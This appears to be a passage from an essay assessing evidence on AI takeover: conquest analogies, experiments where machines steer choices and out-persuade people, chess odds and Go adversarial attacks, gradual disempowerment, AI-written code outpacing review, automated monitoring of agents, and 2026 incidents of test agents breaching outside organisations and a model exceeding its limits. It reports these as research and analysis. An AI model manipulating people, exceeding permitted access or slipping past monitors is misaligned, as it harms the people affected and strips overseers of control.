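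Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain the conquests, because 500 Mexican warriors with the same equipment probably couldn't have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and ruled through him for a while. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings new allies for the next fight.

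A force of 500 that tripled with each victory would exceed 120,000 after five. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that many native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spanish played only a secondary part. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs. The Spanish later broke their treaties with the Tlaxcalans and took control of the whole region. Kokotajlo suggests that people who followed the advice of AI systems might similarly defeat their rivals and then find that the AI systems were in charge.

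Disease also helped the conquerors. Matthew Barnett, one of Kokotajlo's readers, objects that smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war, and that it ruined the Aztec chain of command. Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had already captured the Aztec emperor and found allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He adds that even an empire with 90% fewer people would have vastly outnumbered the invaders. But counting survivors understates the effect of the disease, because losing its officers may weaken an army by far more than the share of soldiers who died. His point about Afonso is better, though Afonso was seizing ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire.

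Nobody has shown that the conquistadors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that Restall rejects the idea that they won by superior cunning and emphasises disease, local rivalries and steel. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small force can take over a much larger society without overwhelming technology, but only indirect evidence about intelligence. Kokotajlo's suggestion that intelligence could give a machine the same benefits that experience gave Cortés is plausible, but the conquests don't test it.

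### Why the choice of cases matters

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his examples, because three such conquerors from one part of Europe within a few decades seem too many for luck. But the three weren't independent, since Pizarro probably copied Cortés. Kokotajlo also mentions perhaps a dozen Spanish parties that starved while wandering the Americas. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Narváez's men had similar weapons to Cortés's, but they found no empire with resentful subjects to recruit. If a conquest takes five victories in a row, each with a 50% chance, one expedition in 32 will succeed by luck, and people will remember that one.

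Comparisons with animals also depend on which animal is chosen. Someone arguing that intelligence doesn't bring control could replace Russell's gorillas with rats, which people have trapped and poisoned for thousands of years without eliminating them. In 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to drive about 20,000 emus out of wheat country, but gave up after killing fewer than a thousand. Gorillas are much easier to wipe out because a female has a baby only about every four years and needs a large area of forest. People also reproduce slowly, but there are 8 billion of them and they live almost everywhere.

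The fungus still shows that a less intelligent party can control a more intelligent one, and Cortés shows that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone else combined. Estimating how often intelligence leads to control would require a list of attempts, including failures, and some measure of each side's intelligence. Even that would reveal little about very large gaps in general intelligence. In nearly every such case, humans are the more intelligent side, and they also have language, skilful hands and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Because these advantages come together, the cases can't show how much intelligence would achieve without the others.

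## Experiments in which machines outthink people

In an experiment, researchers can separate intelligence from other advantages by deciding what each side starts with. They have tested whether machines can steer people's choices, change their opinions, and beat them at chess despite starting without a rook.

### Steering choices with rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, describe a way to train a machine to steer people's choices. They first trained a small neural network to predict a person's next choice from that person's earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second program, the adversary, on this simulated person, because it needed far more practice than real people could have provided. The adversary controlled which choices earned a reward, and it scored whenever the simulated person made the target choice. Finally,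 the adversary set the rewards for real people, while the first network tracked what each person had done so far.

In the main task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever they found a reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it couldn't reward only one of them. It still got people to choose the target square 70% of the time.

The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once a person had settled on the target, it placed the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to look there. Some people tended to try the other square once, find nothing and switch back, so the adversary put a reward there just after they had left.

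The researchers used the same method for two more tasks.

| Task | People who provided training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a square | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target, compared with 50% for an even split |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Trust game, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a random player |
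| Trust game, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | The two players' earnings were closer than with a random player |

In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and had no access to people's responses. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people made more mistakes.

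In the trust game, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any number of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. The selfish adversary returned generous amounts at first, then less and less, and nothing in the last round.

This is an early result, and the effects were modest. If each choice has a 70% chance of matching the machine's target, its entropy falls only from 1 bit to 0.88, so the machine influenced people's choices but was far from controlling them. Much of its power may also have come from deciding where every reward went.

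A later competition on the same task suggests that it did. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning entry, which two of the three designed by hand. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and the pattern stopped whenever someone tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, about as often as they did with the trained adversary. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* presents the competition as a test of whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological principles do, and the winning entry was based on a psychological principle.

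*Behind RaCaS* reports that the same designers also entered a schedule fixed in advance, which reached about 64%. Responding to each person therefore added only about six percentage points. Most of the effect required only the power to set the rewards and a rough idea of how people in general behave.

The steering cost people very little money. Those who faced the winning entry found about 25 rewards on average, as many as they would have found by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28, which earned them about three cents more than the others.

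### Persuading people by text

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against human persuaders who had a strong incentive to win. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether it was an AI system or a person, and rated the proposal again. The AI systems changed opinions by about 13 points, measured against participants who had chatted about something non-political.

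| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Of these, 43 returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They scored about a point higher afterwards, which could have been chance.

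The AI systems' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write replies of about the same length at the same speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasion depends on the number of factual claims. The AI systems made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and groups that made more claims generally changed opinions more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. But the number of claims can't be the only factor, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and did as well as the slowed-down AI systems.

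This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that machines will become much more persuasive than people, at least in writing. But it is stronger evidence of machines' greater speed than of a better understanding of people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies disagree about how much tailoring messages to the individual helps, while facts seem to matter a great deal.

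In another experiment, an AI system competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. The ratio between the total donations must be smaller, because some people give without any persuasion.

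These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

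Controlling a person would mean keeping their views or behaviour where the controller wanted them, whatever else happened in their life. One conversation didn't do that even for a single policy, and the experiment didn't test whether repeated conversations would. A machine could still have a great deal of influence by persuading many people slightly, and that could decide a close referendum. A canvasser would need more than a century of full-time work to talk to a million people for 14 minutes each. Copies of a program could do it in a day, if that many people agreed to talk to them.

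### Chess without a rook

Chess allows a more exact measurement of how far better calculation can make up for fewer resources, because a program can start the game without some of its pieces, which players call giving odds. Players' ratings can then be used to estimate how strong a person has to be to score half the points against a program giving those odds. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

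The table shows estimates for versions of the program Leela Chess Zero that specialise in giving odds. The estimates come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| The program starts without | The person's time for the game | Rating needed to score half |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 90 minutes | About 2600 (strong grandmaster) |
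| A rook | 90 minutes | About 2400 (international master) |
| Two knights | 90 minutes | About 2000 (strong club player) |
| A rook | 3 minutes | About 2900 |
| A queen, while the person gives up a knight | 3 minutes | About 2600 |

Players also get extra time for each move, half a minute in the long games and a second or two in the short ones. The program moves quickly even in the long games. The estimate for two knights is the least certain because it rests on only five games at that time limit, and the program did worse in them than the table suggests.

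In Jerusalem, the program played 31 games without a rook against people with an average rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In three-minute games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. From these results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that having 90 minutes to think instead of three is worth about 600 rating points to a person, which is a very large difference in skill.

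Starting without a queen is a larger handicap. In late 2024, the version of the program that does so performed at a rating between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). A year later, a person needed to be nearly an international master to break even with it in fast games. In March 2026, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead when the program started without its queen and the player started without a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

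The program wins these games by giving people difficult problems until they make a mistake, rather than by playing the moves that would be best against a perfect opponent. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that creating tension is much more important, even if the program has to sacrifice more pawns to do so. In Jerusalem, everyone who had an extra rook and beat the program played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program, while some people lost with over 90%.

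Kaufman's figures may be somewhat generous to his programs, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that statistics from online games are biased in the programs' favour. But superior calculation can clearly make up for a missing rook against most players. It can't make up for every loss of material, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can hold back a cleverer machine by limiting what it has. The limits would have to be strict, though, since a handicap that looks decisive to a person may not be enough.

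People can also use knowledge to make up for weaker calculation. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a player describes beating the program with an old opening.

### The weakness in Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The program learned to exploit KataGo's tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. It gets KataGo to encircle a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late, although people can easily teach a beginner to do so.

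One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use this attack and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. Unlike in chess at odds, the weaker player gave the handicap, and still won by knowing exactly where the program would go wrong.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training, and KataGo then reliably beat the original attacker. But a new attacker, using a larger ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. The researchers then trained a version through nine rounds of attack and defence. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation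 used for the defence, beat this version in 81% of games when it searched less deeply. The researchers also built a program with a different kind of neural network, and it had the same weakness.

These defeats show that a machine can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to control a smarter machine, but the researchers found the weakness by training another program against a copy of KataGo that didn't change between games, not by outthinking KataGo themselves. A machine that detected the attack and adapted would be harder to beat, and if it controlled something dangerous, people might not get many attempts.

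The adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment also practised on a stand-in for its opponent, an approximate model of people. Its success rate fell from 76% against the model to 70% against real participants. Developers, by contrast, can copy a program exactly and look for its weaknesses in private, which gives them an important advantage if they do so before giving the program any power.

### From games to the world

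Chess has fixed rules, and a program that starts without a rook can't buy another. Outside chess, a machine might overcome its initial handicap by using a small advantage to earn money or gain access to more computers. But people can also change the rules there. A company can decide that a program must wait a day before making a large payment, while a grandmaster who keeps losing three-minute games can't demand 90 minutes halfway through.

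Chess and Go players also see the whole board, so whoever calculates better usually finds better moves. In business or war, much of the relevant information is hidden, and small errors can grow until even excellent calculation is useless. But hidden information can also favour the machine. In the experiments with rewards, the machine knew where every reward was, while the participants didn't know that anything was trying to steer them. If they had known, some might have tried the other square more often.

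Each participant also faced the machine alone, whereas someone deciding how to vote can ask a friend or hear the opposing case, perhaps from another AI system. That might cancel much of the machine's persuasive advantage, though Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever supplies the AI to both sides could still favour one of them. Machines could also work together, including with copies of themselves.

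People can also refuse to play. In the trust game, a person who kept all 20 units in every round would leave the adversary with nothing, however clever it was. The students who faced extortion in the prisoner's dilemma often refused to cooperate, even though refusing cost them money. Refusing is much harder for someone who depends on the other side. A person whose only income was what the adversary paid back would probably have to keep sending it money, even after noticing that it returned a little less each time.

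## AI systems in use

People could lose control to AI systems in two ways. They could hand over decisions until they can't take them back, much as a player in the trust game might come to depend on the adversary, or a system could act against its instructions. AI systems in use provide evidence about both, but more about delegation. Many companies now delegate decisions to AI systems every day, and a few measure this delegation.

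*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with no single responsible agent and no defining event, which makes it easy to miss. A hospital might let software order its supplies, then schedule its nurses, then decide which patients to see first. Each step might work well and save money, but after twenty years the staff might no longer know how to run the hospital without the software.

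### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system ever tried to take it. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but perhaps more because these institutions can't function without human work and cooperation.

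Companies supply coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because they earn wages. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If machines did most of the work more cheaply, most of that income would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

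Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that runs on AI to today's rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can give less attention to their citizens. If taxes on workers provide 90% of a government's revenue, a strike by a third of the workers costs it 30% of its revenue. If AI companies provide 90% and workers only 10%, the same strike costs it about 3%.

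Culture also depends on people. An ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become. Machines could keep spreading an ideology no matter how much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues, like Aguirre, expect competition between companies and between governments to drive the change. People also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. If few students learn Japanese because software translates it well, eventually few people may be able to tell when the software is wrong.

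Different institutions might not keep each other in check. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for instance, Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and that the companies could use their wealth to influence its laws.

In relative disempowerment, people could be richer than they are today but have little say in what happens, so it might not look like a disaster. In absolute disempowerment, machines could outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to meet their basic needs. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so giving machines the right goals wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

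### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also thinks that fear of powerful AI might cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

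Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about successful resistance. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but mainly give reasons why coordination would be difficult. His criticism makes the outcome they describe less certain, though it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Resistance would have the best chance while employers and governments still needed people. In the example above, a strike that costs the government 30% of its revenue today would later cost it only 3%, so people who waited for clear evidence of harm might have little bargaining power left.

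Established institutions can also protect people whose labour they do not need. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, but governments in rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. These are mild tests, however, because Norway still taxes its workers, and pensioners live among millions of workers who expect to retire themselves. Human officials and police also still carry out election results, jobs that Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to take over.

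### Code written faster than people can check it

Software companies provide some of the best measurements of delegation because they record who wrote each change to a program and who checked it. Developers submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reads before it takes effect.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month, and by then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The table shows approximately how review changed.

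| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Using AI tools, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People checked more code than before, but the amount of code grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 later. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, and the number that received a written comment rose from about 39 to 65.

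The code didn't become obviously worse. Developers were no more likely than before to undo earlier changes, and they didn't open more bug fixes than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues point out that such measures miss many defects and hard-to-maintain code. They also studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit developers' spending on it, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere.

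The company still controlled its software, because its managers could reverse the change. To restore human review to 89% of pull requests, people would have to review about 30% more, or the company would have to accept about a quarter fewer. Restoring the old share of written comments would be harder, since people would have to comment on nearly twice as many. Both would be expensive but possible, though less realistic if the engineers who understood the code left and nobody else learned it.

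The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose writing code takes 60% of a project's time and checking it takes 40%. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the project takes 6% + 40% = 46% of its original time, and checking accounts for 87% of that. If the company also stopped human checking, the project would take only 6% of its original time. So the faster AI writes code, the more a company gains by dropping human review, which is the kind of competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

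*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes instructions from the software company StrongDM forbidding humans from reviewing its code. It also reports a survey in which developers found AI review useful, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up. Even when people are involved, they may not check the code independently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes research showing that people often steer the AI that wrote the code instead of examining the result themselves.

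Other developers have resisted, as Jedlička would expect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, have introduced rules that let contributors use AI if they disclose it and keep a person involved. Projects with these rules have more disclosure and more extensive review. The rules may not be the cause, since careful projects are probably more likely to adopt them. But they show that some people are trying to limit delegation while they still can.

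### Claude's part in developing Claude

Delegation matters more when the work is building the next AI system. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

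So "leads" doesn't mean that Claude decides what Anthropic should research. The 26% is also uncertain, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. If the models wrongly rated one in ten "collaborates" tasks as "leads", the true figure would be about 19%. But a constant bias would also have raised the February figure, so it probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

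METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. METR warned that the estimate might hold only for well-specified tasks, and according to Globaia it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He also accepted that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check.

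Faster development makes supervision harder even if every system behaves well. If researchers need eight months to understand each model, they have four months to spare when a new one arrives every twelve months, but they fall further behind with each release when one arrives every six.

Anthropic's monitoring figures show that it already relies mainly on machines to supervise its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. About 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Checking each decision for ten seconds would take over 17,000 people working full time. Instead, an automated monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A separate system examined records of the agents' work afterwards. Each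 week it flagged about 100,000 records for more automated review and passed about 50 to people. Business Today reports that the system flagged one or two records in every thousand, so people saw about one in every one or two million.

Reviewing fifty records a week may be enough if the monitors choose the right ones, but people can't easily check that without reading many of the records the monitors didn't flag. If the monitors share a blind spot with the agents they watch, the most serious problems might never reach a person.

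### Agents that acted without permission

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. One incident, from 11 to 13 July, affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, which dated back to April.

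Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. It stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

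In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set for it.

The incidents are evidence that developers can't yet rely on their agents to respect limits. They also weaken LeCun's argument that engineers would notice dangerous behaviour and correct it. Engineers did correct it, but in July the company whose systems the agents had entered raised the alarm before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. For a few days OpenAI lost control of what some agents did, but this fell well short of a general loss of human control. The pauses and the shelved release are evidence that people could still decide whether to train the models and whether to sell them.

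Neither kind of evidence shows what a far more capable system would do. Such a system might understand its limits better and respect them, or break them without leaving traces that anyone could find. People can pause only in response to problems they know about, so a record of successful pauses is weak evidence about problems that a system has hidden. The pauses also worked on systems that people could still switch off, and people might not be able to switch off a system capable of seizing power.

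Companies also have to be able to pause without falling too far behind their competitors. OpenAI's pause lasted only weeks. The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that if one company paused alone, another would simply take the lead, and that several companies in different countries would need a way to verify that the others had slowed down too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, during the same review in which METR found that Anthropic itself was speeding up.

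Pausing AI agents will probably become more disruptive as companies delegate more work to them. If agents lead a quarter of a company's research, switching them off for a month delays that quarter, and people can carry on with the rest. If agents lead nearly all of it, and the staff no longer know how to do the work themselves, the same pause stops the company almost completely. Its managers would then have a strong reason to keep the agents running after a worrying incident, even if they could still switch them off.
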